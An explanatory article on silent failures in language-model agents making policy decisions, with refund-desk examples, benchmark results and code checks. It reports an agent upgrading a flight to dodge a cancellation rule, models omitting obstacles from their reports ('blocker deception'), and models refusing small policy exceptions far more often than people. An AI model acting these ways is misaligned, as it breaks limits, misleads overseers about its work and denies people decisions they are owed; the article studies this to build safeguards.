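# Silent failures in language-model decision systems: how policy-driven decisions go wrong unseen, and how to find them

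## What these systems decide, and when a failure is silent

A policy-driven decision is a decision about one case that should follow from a written policy, such as whether a customer gets a refund, whether a claimant qualifies for unemployment benefit, or whether a document is good enough proof of identity to open a bank account. For a long time organisations gave this work to clerks who read the rules, or to conventional software in which programmers had coded the rules one by one. Some now give part of it to a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to read and write ordinary prose. The model gets the policy as a document, much as a new clerk would, along with tools, which are software functions for looking up and changing records. Engineers call a model that acts through tools an agent.

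In customer service, *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS has since extended the same product line. In public benefits, Nevada's employment agency prepared in 2026 to let a Google-run tool write rulings on unemployment appeals for a human referee to sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

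### One decision, from request to log entry

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. Its policy has two rules. The shop refunds an unopened item if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and it gives no refund on clearance goods.

On 6 June a customer asks for a refund on an unopened kettle. She mentions that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour who then went away, so she didn't get it until 12 May. The model has the policy text in its instructions, along with her message. It calls a lookup tool and gets the order record, which shows one kettle, sold at full price and delivered on 3 May. That was 34 days ago, over the 30-day limit, so the model decides to refuse. It then issues a tool call, a short structured command that names a function and fills in its fields. This one closes the request with the outcome "refused" and the reason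 "outside 30 days". The software behind the tool confirms that the order exists and that the fields are in the proper form, then changes the database. The customer receives a polite explanation. The log records the time, the request number, the function and the word "success".

Nothing in that chain malfunctioned. But the customer had the kettle for only 25 days, and the point of the rule is presumably to give people a month to change their minds about goods they actually have. Most managers would want her to get the refund, at least once someone had confirmed the story with the courier. (The confirmation matters. An agent that acts on whatever a customer tells it has a different fault, and a costlier one.)

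*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines systems in which the policy exists only in a prose document. The tool checks the form of the command, so compliance depends entirely on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes to a record. The paper's test bed is the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline's policy document warns twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out.

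*Soteria* (2026), a paper on planning and enforcement for agents, shows the sequence with real tool calls in a trace from the same benchmark. A customer asks the agent, built on GPT-5.4-mini, to cancel two reservations. The agent looks up both reservations and the customer's profile, then unnecessarily looks up both reservations again. It upgrades one reservation to business class because that makes it eligible for cancellation, and cancels the other without checking whether it is eligible. The benchmark awards full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, and counts 29 violations of its formal version of the rules across 50 airline tasks.

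The upgrade is open to dispute. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the expected one, so a full match suggests that the benchmark's reference answer also includes the upgrade. If so, the benchmark's makers and *Soteria* interpret the same policy differently.

### Exception cases, wrong refusals and wrong grants

The kettle is an exception case. In such a case, the policy's literal wording and its purpose lead to different decisions, or the wording does not cover the situation. Of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, 300 are exception cases, or about ten a day. For example, a customer returns an unopened lamp on day 12, as the rule requires, but her bank has already reversed the card payment, so a refund would pay her twice. Another customer wants to return a download code, and nobody who wrote the rules considered what "unopened" means for a code.

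Refusing a request the organisation should have granted, such as the kettle, is a wrong refusal, and granting one it should have refused, such as the lamp, is a wrong grant. Both are judged against the reference decision, which is the decision that qualified reviewers, or the later facts, show to have been right. For the lamp, a bank statement is enough to establish the reference decision. For the download code, two experienced reviewers might well disagree, in which case the shop has to decide what its policy is before it can say whether the model followed it.

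A stricter definition would avoid this trouble. *How LLM Decision Agents Break*, a paper on consequential decisions in regulated settings, counts a failure only when a model violates a stated operative rule under controlled conditions. Such failures are easy to reproduce and hard to dispute, which helps in a laboratory. But the definition leaves out too much for someone running a refund desk, because it would exclude cases like the kettle, where the model refused but followed the stated rule exactly.

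### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a wrong decision or action that produces no error, alert or other signal to the people responsible for the system. Other ways the kettle request could go wrong help show what this covers.

Some failures are visible. If the order database is down, the lookup fails, the request ends in an error, and an engineer gets an alert. This is a crash, and no decision has gone out. If the model replies that it cannot determine the delivery date and passes the request to a person, it has refused to answer, and the case stays open in that person's queue. (This differs from a wrong refusal, in which the model decides the case by incorrectly denying the request.) If the model issues a refund of €4,000 for a €40 kettle and the payment software rejects the amount, the mistake is visible and no money has moved.

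Reddy and colleagues draw much the same boundary. They study valid commands that change a record against the policy, and exclude crashes, malformed commands and explicit refusals. They also show how much the boundary depends on the tool. The benchmark's retail tool for cancelling an order returns an error if the order is not pending, which exposes a mistake that the airline's tool would have let through. In the airline case, the operator sees a clean transcript and a successful final message, and the agent may confidently report that the task is complete.

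*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in production, uses "silent failure" to mean an error signal that never reaches a human in a form they can act on. Policy-driven decisions need the wider definition because a wrong decision often produces no error signal at all, as in the kettle case.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on the person and the time. The customer knows the same day that she has no refund, but the shop will not know that she should have had one until she complains, a reviewer comes across her case, or someone asks the courier.

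### Gray failure, the older idea

Engineers of large computer systems described a similar problem, which they called gray failure, well before language models made decisions. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) drew on faults in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. It described components that appear to work while having serious problems, whereas designers of reliable systems had mostly assumed that a component either works or stops. Huang and colleagues attributed most of the service incidents they had seen to such faults.

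Their model has a system, the applications that depend on it, and an observer, monitoring software that probes the system and reports on its health. If the observer and the applications both detect a failure, the system has crashed in the ordinary way. If the observer reports a problem that affects no application, either the system's backups are handling it or the alarm is false. In a gray failure, at least one application has problems while the observer reports good health, a mismatch called differential observability.

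One of their examples concerns a virtual machine, a rented computer that exists only as software on a larger one. If the machine crashes, the monitoring agents report it dead and the system reboots it. But if it loses its network connection and keeps running, the agents inside it still report that it is healthy, so the system takes no action even though the customer cannot log in.

In a second example, a storage server runs low on free space, but the managing software still lists it as healthy and sends it data to write. The server crashes, restarts, returns to the healthy list and receives more data. Eventually the managing software takes it out of service and copies its contents to other servers, which then run short of space too. By the time both the observer and the applications detect a problem, it has spread.

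Huang and colleagues concluded that engineers should try to narrow the gap between what different parts of a system register as failure. In a later talk, *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) described how Azure had applied the idea.

The refund desk partly fits this model, with customers in place of the applications and the dashboard as the observer. But the owner of the unreachable virtual machine knows that it is unreachable, whereas a customer who gets a courteous refusal citing a real rule may simply accept it. The customer with the lamp, who was paid twice, has no reason to write in. In both cases, neither the dashboard nor the customer reports a problem, so under the 2017 scheme the system would count as healthy, or at worst as having a minor hidden fault. Policy-driven decisions can therefore be harder to monitor than the cloud systems the model came from, because listening to the people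 affected will reveal only some of the failures that the dashboard misses.

### Three layers of signal

An operator can learn about such a system at several levels, some of which take much more work than others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers. It separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service runs consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. For policy-driven decisions, it helps to divide functionality monitoring again, because "works as intended" can refer to a whole month's output or to a single customer's case.

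Software checks within seconds whether each of the 10,000 requests ran, using response times, error codes and completed tool calls. This is the easiest check to make, and the kettle request passed it.

The operator next checks whether the averages look right, using aggregate metrics. Each is a single number computed over all cases: the share of requests granted, the average customer rating, the share closed without a human, or the accuracy on a set of test cases. These take more effort to collect but still arrive daily or weekly. The kettle case adds one refusal to the count in a month when the shop expects many.

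The last question is whether the decision was right, which no measurement of the system can show. Someone has to open the case, find out when the parcel actually arrived, consider the purpose of the 30-day rule and write down a reference decision. Otherwise, the shop has to wait for later evidence, such as the bank's notice about the lamp. No organisation reviews every request this way, because doing so would remove most of the reason for using the model.

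Good results at one layer are weak evidence about the next. The Nevada project shows how the layers mix in practice. Its contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the tool's decision correct. That figure is an average, but it is based on judgements of individual cases, which makes it a much better measure than completed requests or customer ratings. Tests on old appeals found that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director said that staff had fixed both faults. A ruling with either fault can still come out promptly and in good form, so it took people who knew the right answer to find them.

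Tests on old appeals may not show how the tool will handle new ones. Rao and colleagues note that tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. In Nevada, a referee is supposed to judge each new case before signing the ruling, but a referee who signs without rereading the file has not checked whether the ruling is right. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that human reviewers could come to trust the tool's decisions too much.

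### Brittleness

A system is brittle when it performs well on the cases its designers expected but fails after a change in the case, the rules or the setting that a competent clerk would consider small. At the refund desk, a change in the case might be one added sentence about a neighbour. A change in the rules might be a new 14-day limit for electronics, which the model applies to headphones but overlooks for a kettle with a digital display. A change in the setting might be a new courier whose records put the month before the day, so the system reads 3 May as 5 March and a punctual customer appears to be months late.

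Brittleness differs from ordinary inaccuracy because the mistakes cluster in cases nobody thought to test. A modest random sample would give a fair picture of a desk whose mistakes were spread evenly across all requests, but it can miss these clusters. *How LLM Decision Agents Break* proposes building the smallest realistic set-up that triggers the same failure every time, then trying each proposed repair in other set-ups to see what else it changes. Testing the repair elsewhere matters as much as reproducing the failure, because a repair tuned to one cluster may not work on the next. For example, an instruction to trust customers about delivery dates would correct the decision about the kettle, but the desk would then also pay anyone willing to invent a neighbour.

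A brittle system can fail loudly. If the new courier's dates had been unreadable, the lookup would have crashed on the first morning and someone would have fixed it within hours. But the reversed dates are still valid, so the requests run without an error and the system sends refusals that correctly cite the 30-day rule.

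## How a wrong decision completes without an error, and which checks stop it

The tool that closed the kettle request had none of the refund policy's rules built in, so it would also have refunded clearance goods. It is a permissive tool, meaning that it carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

### A prose policy and a permissive tool

Reddy and colleagues measured how often an agent with such tools fails. They ran one built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, five times each. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool returned an error.

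That 78% probably overstates how often the agent broke a rule, because it also includes runs where the agent left the database wrong by not changing a booking it should have changed.

The agent was also inconsistent. It succeeded on all five attempts in only four of the 50 tasks (8.0%). Someone who tried each task once would have concluded that the agent could handle about 15 of them. Retrying doesn't solve this in live use, because the agent handles each customer once and no error shows which runs need repeating.

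As a remedy, Reddy and colleagues tested a pre-execution check, which some papers call a gate. It is ordinary code that checks a proposed action against a policy rule and current records before the action takes effect. If the action breaks the rule, the database stays unchanged and the model receives the reason, so it can try something else. The check uses no second model and always gives the same answer for the same proposal and records.

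They wrote four checks. The first blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken allow it. The second blocks baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy. The third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks any change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

With all four checks in place, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval on the gain of 4 to 21 percentage points. Fifteen fresh runs of every task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8.0% to 26.0%, which matters more to an operator than the average. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

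The checks differed greatly in how often they were right to block an action. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that action. Their comparison included a fifth check, on the cheapest fares, that they had left out of the main set.

| Check | Actions blocked | Rightly | Wrongly | Share right | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
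| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Cheapest fares | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage check blocked 40 changes that customers should have received. At a refund desk, a check like that would produce wrong refusals, each with an official-looking reason. An operator therefore has to audit the checks as well as the model.

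Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the 12-point gain. The last column only partly supports this. Removing that check lowered success and removing any other check raised it, so the other checks seem to have reduced success. But the drop from removing the cancellation check was only 2 points, which is small if it accounts for most of the gain.

The cancellation check had its clearest effect on a task in which the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The code checked the booking itself, so the customer's false information could not affect the result. But blocking a wrong action does not ensure that the agent finds the right one. On another task, the agent repeatedly proposed forbidden changes, had each one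 rejected, and never found a permitted way to help, so it failed all five runs.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, started higher and still improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. The evidence for this gain is weaker because Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment, and the confidence interval reaches almost to zero. The checks blocked something in 43 of the 250 runs, although some of those blocks may have been mistaken, given the baggage check's record. OpenAI has since released several more capable models, which may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

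The added checks did not help on the benchmark's retail tasks, which served as a control because the retail tools already enforce many of their own rules. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference within chance, and a programming mistake in one check explains much of the drop. Operators should therefore put rules inside the tools they own and use separate checks for tools they cannot change.

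Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the same policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. They also did not test whether repeating the four rules forcefully in the model's instructions would have worked as well. On eight tasks chosen because they had many violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12, so a vendor's demonstration on selected cases may overstate a safeguard's benefit.

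### A check for the refund desk

For the online shop, a check on the tool that closes requests could look like this in Python. The shop's software runs the check after the model proposes an outcome and before the database changes.

```python
def check_outcome(proposal, request, order, payment):
    if order is None or order.delivered_on is None:
        return "refer", "no delivery date on record"

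    days = (request.received_on - order.delivered_on).days
    if days < 0:
        return "refer", "request is dated before delivery"

    if proposal.outcome == "refund":
        if order.clearance:
            return "block", "clearance goods"
        if payment.already_returned:
            return "block", "customer already has the money back"
        if proposal.amount > order.price_paid:
            return "block", "amount is above the price paid"
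        if days > 30:
            return "refer", f"delivered {days} days before request"

    if proposal.outcome == "refuse":
        if proposal.reason == "outside 30 days" and days <= 30:
            return "block", "request was within 30 days"

    return "allow", ""
```

"Block" sends the reason back to the model, which may propose something else. After a second block, the case should go to a person, because otherwise the agent may loop, as it did in the airline task. "Refer" sends the case to a person immediately. The code counts days until the request arrives, not until the model processes it, because otherwise a backlog would cause many wrong refusals.

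The second test for refunds stops the refund for the lamp from the first section, whose buyer's bank had already reversed the payment, provided the bank's notice has reached the payment record. The checks also stop refunds on clearance goods. If the model proposes to refund the kettle, the check correctly refers the case to a person. But the model proposed to refuse the refund, giving 34 days as the reason, and the check allows the refusal because 34 days is over the 30-day limit.

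More testing against the rule's wording would not change that, because the wording itself was wrong. The shop could refer every refusal for lateness to a person, which would catch the kettle case, but that person would also have to review many routine cases. Rules that require discretion need a different method.

The shop also has to decide what happens when the check crashes, for example because a field was renamed. Reddy and colleagues let the action through and logged the fault, which was reasonable in an experiment where they were trying not to add false blocks. This seems wrong for a refund desk, because a renamed field could turn off the check for every case while requests kept completing. Referring the cases to a person makes the fault visible within the hour, because the queue fills up.

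A check can also stop working without crashing. In the personal-assistant system that Wu runs, 67 automatic checks ran an empty string instead of their code for months, and each one reported a pass. Wu found them after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't fire. The shop could run a similar test by keeping a dummy clearance order, proposing a refund on it every day and confirming that the refund is blocked.

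### Which rules can become code

Every test in the refund check depends on a fact in a database field, and two competent people looking at it would agree on the answer. This is roughly the limit of what such a check can decide. Reddy and colleagues formally require that the current records and the proposed action be enough to decide the rule. They exclude policies that call for legal interpretation, human judgement or resolving an ambiguity.

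de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tried such a division on bank decisions. They work at the research laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the cases were invented: 300 credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screenings and similar reviews. Each came with a risk score from 0 to 1, a score for how complete the file was, an amount, and warning flags for matters such as money laundering or insider dealing. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline.

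In one arm of the experiment, the model had the policy as text and applied it alone. In the other, code decided some cases before the model saw them. It declined cases with both a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9. It escalated cases with an insider flag, and cases with both an amount over $1 million and a risk score above 0.7. It deferred cases whose files were less than 15% complete. After the model decided, another rule overrode its decision if the file was less than 30% complete. These rules settled 32.7% of the cases. The model decided the rest, including all those that depended on the customer's history, the jurisdiction or the other party's risk, which no coded rule used. The model also had to meet minimum standards for the length and variety of its arguments, and the software generated three candidate answers before choosing one.

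Agreement with the reference decisions rose from 0.43 to 0.88 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The share of empty deferrals fell from 27% to 7%. An empty deferral gives whoever picks up the case nothing to work with, as in "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation".

Both results should be treated with caution. The scoring gave full marks to every deferral the code wrote because its template names the threshold and the missing item. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote were empty, so the model had not become better at explaining itself. The accuracy comparison favoured the coded rules because a rule-based formula had produced the reference decisions from the same kinds of scores and flags. The coded rules also settled only a third of the cases, so they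 cannot account for the whole 49-point rise in accuracy, and at least 16 of those points came from other parts of the set-up.

When de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González removed information from the files in a stress test, the deferrals stayed specific but the correlation fell to 0.29. The reference decisions came from the complete files, so deferring a case for lack of documents often counted as a mistake. A manager might prefer those deferrals to confident guesses, but a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between them.

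At the refund desk, the clearance rule, the price limit and the duplicate-payment rule can all be written as code. So can the 30-day count, as long as late cases go to a person instead of being refused automatically. Software can check whether a kettle is "unopened" once the warehouse records an inspection result, but it cannot check download codes because the shop has not decided what the word means for them. Deciding whether to believe the story about the neighbour takes judgement, but software can request the courier's delivery record first. Each coded rule is a second copy of the policy, so someone has to update it whenever the written policy changes.

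### When a lookup returns the wrong data

A pre-execution check compares the proposal with the records, so it can approve a wrong decision if it gets the wrong records. Suppose the shop's order lookup expects a field called "order_id" and the model sends "order_no". A strict lookup would return an error, but this one ignores the unknown field and returns the customer's most recent order, a toaster delivered last week. The toaster meets the date requirements and isn't on clearance, so both the model and the check approve a refund for the wrong item.

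Lookups this lax are common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data. Eleven answered at least one mistake with a success code and wrong data. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Six cut a long page of results short without notice, and three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. Some databases had more than one of these faults.

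Dip and colleagues tested how agents handle such answers by building a catalogue of 400 records and asking agents how many matched two or three conditions. They planted faults that persisted however often the agent asked. The agent saw only the count, so it could not check the records by eye. Across seven openly available models, 74.0% of the answers under these faults were wrong.

Their detector uses a little arithmetic. The orders delivered in May that were kettles, plus the orders delivered in May that were not kettles, must equal all the orders delivered in May. In symbols, with N for the count that the database returns:

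N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose there were 120 orders in May, ten of them for kettles. If the database ignores the kettle filter, it returns 120 for the count of kettle orders and 110 for the count of other orders, which add up to 230 instead of 120. The software around the model sends the extra queries itself, and the check doesn't require the true answer.

Detecting a bad count was easier than stopping the agents from reporting it. When the software passed on a plain warning that the count had failed the test, 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but gave the number anyway. Adding a short instruction that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut the wrong answers to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The same instruction without the warning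 made almost no difference. When the software withheld the suspect number and accepted only counts that had passed the test, 1.7% of the answers were wrong.

Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed a similar pattern. Without protection, they gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of the faulty runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. Withholding brought all three to 1.4% or less.

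However, the method makes the agent mostly stop answering. Under faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other answers became "cannot be determined". The method also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues devised after finishing the method, the software by itself still released wrong counts 24.5% of the time, down from 61.1%.

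Counting catalogue records is quite different from deciding refunds, but the result about permission also applies to the design of the tool. If the shop's tool accepts only "refund" and "refuse", a model with a doubtful delivery date has to pick one. The tool should also accept "refer", and the model's instructions should say that this is an acceptable way to end a case. The shop can also copy the simplest defence in the study. When Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine real databases, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. Rejecting any request that used a field outside the database's published list reduced this to 21.0%, as good as the full method. For the toaster, comparing the returned order number with the requested one would be enough.

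Some wrong data pass every such comparison because they were once right. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed tasks to five agents with one tool result altered. The agents generally handled timeouts and error messages well. All five did worst when the altered result was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty; the strongest handled 29 of 40 such cases and the weakest 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five reported the 2011 census figure as current, although the result included the year. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from three cases in ten to all ten. Its success on stale data stayed at three or four in ten with every remedy tried, because a retry returns the same old figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote these cases themselves, so the rates are weak evidence of how often live systems encounter them.

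The refund desk can guard against old data by storing the time of the last update with each record and referring a case when the courier's entry is more than, say, a day old. An empty result needs separate handling, because "No delivery found" may mean that the parcel never arrived or that the courier has not uploaded today's file yet.

### When an error message turns into prose

A conventional program usually stops when it receives an error message where it expected a date, but a language model can carry on because it can write something plausible about any text, including an error message.

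Wu documents how this happened in a personal assistant that summarises notes and news for its owner. One malformed character in a web page broke a request to the model, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function wrote this message into the channel that carried the data, so the next step saved a batch of error messages as findings from the owner's notes. A model instructed to look for common themes in those findings then produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was having no such crisis. The system delivered the analysis as part of the routine digest. The most important repair was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel.

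The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in spring 2026. Four are of this type, and in one of those the false text came from a backup script rather than a model. The other 18 had more ordinary causes, such as a forgotten installation step or an alert that lost its explanation on the way to the owner. All 22 went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 60-day case was a failing backup. The operating system was blocking access to the disk, and it blocked the diagnostic tools too, so they returned nothing, which was recorded as normal during the investigation.

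People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading what the system had sent and finding it strange. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks would have prevented none of them and given a partial early warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would block a repeat, at least in part, for 13 of the 15 (87%). Twelve of the 15 involved something that nobody had thought to check.

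These figures describe one system, whose operators, one person and Claude, classified the incidents without an independent reader. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, also helped build the system, wrote up the incidents with Wu and drafted the paper. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and a refund desk with 10,000 cases a month has no owner who reads every output. The study also left out incidents that the tests caught, which makes the tests look worse than they were. The contrast between no incidents prevented and 13 repeats blocked is still believable, because a check covers a mistake that someone has already imagined. An operator can therefore expect a new check to stop repeats of the failure that prompted it, but can't rely on it to stop a different one.

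At the refund desk, the model is most likely to treat an error message as data when it reads the courier's status field. If the courier's server is down and the field contains "503 service unavailable", the model may send the customer a message saying that the courier has confirmed a problem with the service, and then issue the refund. To prevent this, the system should check the field before passing it to the model. If the field contains anything other than a date or one of a short list of status codes, the run should stop with a visible error.

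### Missing pages and misread words

The data can also be correct but incomplete when they reach the model. In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had to review its contracts with outside companies. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program to identify contracts the VA could do without. ProPublica obtained the code and reported on it that June. The program used older large language models from OpenAI that were available through the VA, and it flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

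The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica found that the model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth a few tens of thousands. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field but still flagged it, on the grounds that nothing showed a link to patient care and the work was presumably administrative. The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

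None of this produced an error, because cutting a document short and filling a form with "not found" are both valid operations. Three small checks would have caught much of it. Software can compare the length of the document with the length of the text the model received, and stop if they differ. It can reject a decision if a required field is empty. It can also compare each contract value with the government's public spending database. Experts consulted by ProPublica pointed out that this database already had the right figures. They also thought the instructions were too vague to apply, which no check on the input can fix.

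How much harm followed is unclear. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff later corrected the errors. The department also described several rounds of review by its employees. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, but this doesn't establish that the flags were the reason. Records of the cancellations are also poor. According to a later ProPublica report, Democratic members of the Senate's veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, while the department's lists had dozens fewer and contained significant errors.

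In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was hiring in large numbers, and new recruits with police experience could take a four-week online course instead of the longer training. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relays an NBC News report that an AI résumé-scanning tool had put people without that experience on the short course. According to Futurism's account of the same report, the tool accepted any résumé containing the word "officer", including those of mall security officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. It sent most new applicants to the short course. The agency began calling recruits back for training. Nobody has given a figure for how many were wrongly placed.

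Nothing in the officials' description shows that this system was a language model. It accepted every text that contained one word, as a simple keyword filter does, and a current language model would probably distinguish a police officer from someone who wants to be one. The case is relevant here because a valid category went into a valid field, and the training schedule followed from it. A check could have required the name of a police employer and dates of service, confirmed by a person, before it allowed the short course.

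### Obstacles that the model leaves out

An agent sometimes encounters an error and finishes without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), devotes a page to the behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

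These are a company's tests of its own models, and they do not measure how often a refund agent would do the same. But if a courier lookup timed out, a refund agent could decide from the order record alone and still write in its closing note that it had reviewed the delivery details. A supervisor who samples closing notes would find nothing wrong with this one.

The shop does not need the model's account, because its own log contains the timeout. A pre-execution check can list the lookups that each outcome requires, compare them with the calls that succeeded for that case, and refer the case if one is missing. This resembles the read-before-changing check in the airline experiment, where one block in five was a mistake, so the list of required lookups needs some care. The check also shows only that the courier's record reached the model, which may still have ignored the line that mentions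 a neighbour.

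## Cases the policy did not foresee

Whoever wrote the 30-day rule presumably did not consider parcels that spend nine days in a neighbour's hall, and no pre-execution check can make up for that omission. A longer policy could cover this case, but it would miss others.

### Why every policy has gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it "specifies obligations in every possible state of the world", and they don't expect to find one. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, apply this idea to language models and give the usual reasons why contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee every situation, and negotiating a clause for a rare one costs more than it is worth. Some gaps are deliberate. An athlete may avoid asking for an injury clause because the request would hint at an existing injury. A shop has a similar reason to leave the exception for the neighbour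 out of its published policy, since publishing it would tell every late customer which story to use.

When people meet a case the rule did not foresee, they reinterpret the rule or renegotiate it. For example, a clerk phones the courier or asks a supervisor. A model can do the same only if its tools let it refer the case to someone.

Exception cases differ in what is needed to settle them. In the table below, the airline example comes from *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), an audit of the policies in τ²-bench. The flour, shirt and red light examples come from DiSorbo and colleagues.

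| Kind of case | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial breach | A friend wants flour for no more than $10, and the cheapest costs $10.01 | A decision on how much tolerance the limit has |
| Breach without fault | A shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and this one arrived torn | Evidence that the customer's account is true |
| Conflicting rules | Nobody may change a basic economy flight, but anybody may upgrade the cabin, after which the ticket is no longer basic economy | A ruling on how the two rules combine |
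| Silence | A customer returns a download code under a rule about "unopened" goods | A new rule |
| Emergency | A driver at a red light on an empty road sees someone faint on the pavement ahead | Whoever is there, because asking takes too long |

The kettle case breaches the policy, but no one is at fault. The lamp case has the opposite problem, because the policy's wording allows a refund that makes no sense when the buyer's bank has already returned her money.

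### What 303 people and 13 models decided

DiSorbo and colleagues wrote ten situations, each with a simple policy and a request that breaks it. Each situation has six versions, which differ mainly in how far the request departs from the policy. In one situation, the price of flour ranges from $10.01 to $25. In another, a business loan applicant's credit score is between 1 and 301 points below the bank's minimum. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific, judged one randomly chosen version of each situation, answering yes or no and then giving a reason. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

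Most people made exceptions for breaches that were small or blameless. For example, 92.3% would buy the flour at one cent over the limit, 83.3% would run the red light for someone who had fainted, 79.1% would hand out food stamps at once to a family one dollar over the income limit, and 72.7% would accept the torn shirt. People also cared about the size of the breach. While 59.6% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond the delivery radius, only 9.4% would deliver it 15 miles beyond.

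The models mostly refused, regardless of the size of the breach. There were ten situations, each in six versions. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Those counts are weaker evidence than they seem. DiSorbo and colleagues set the randomness of replies to zero where the model allowed it, so a thousand requests to GPT-4o-mini would mostly have produced the same answer a thousand times. The significance test treated each reply as a separate decision, although the real sample was ten situations. The size of the gap is better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 45.3 percentage points.

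In all ten situations, the policy forbids something that people might allow. None tests the reverse, as in the lamp case, where the policy allows something that people would forbid. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model is sticking to the wording or just tends to say no. This matters at a refund desk, where a model that sticks to the wording would refund the lamp.

The questions also did not include an option to ask anyone. In one reply about the flour at $10.01, GPT-4o declined to buy it and suggested telling the friend about the price. That seems sensible if the friend is likely to answer the phone, but the experiment counted the reply as a refusal.

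### What moved the models closer to people

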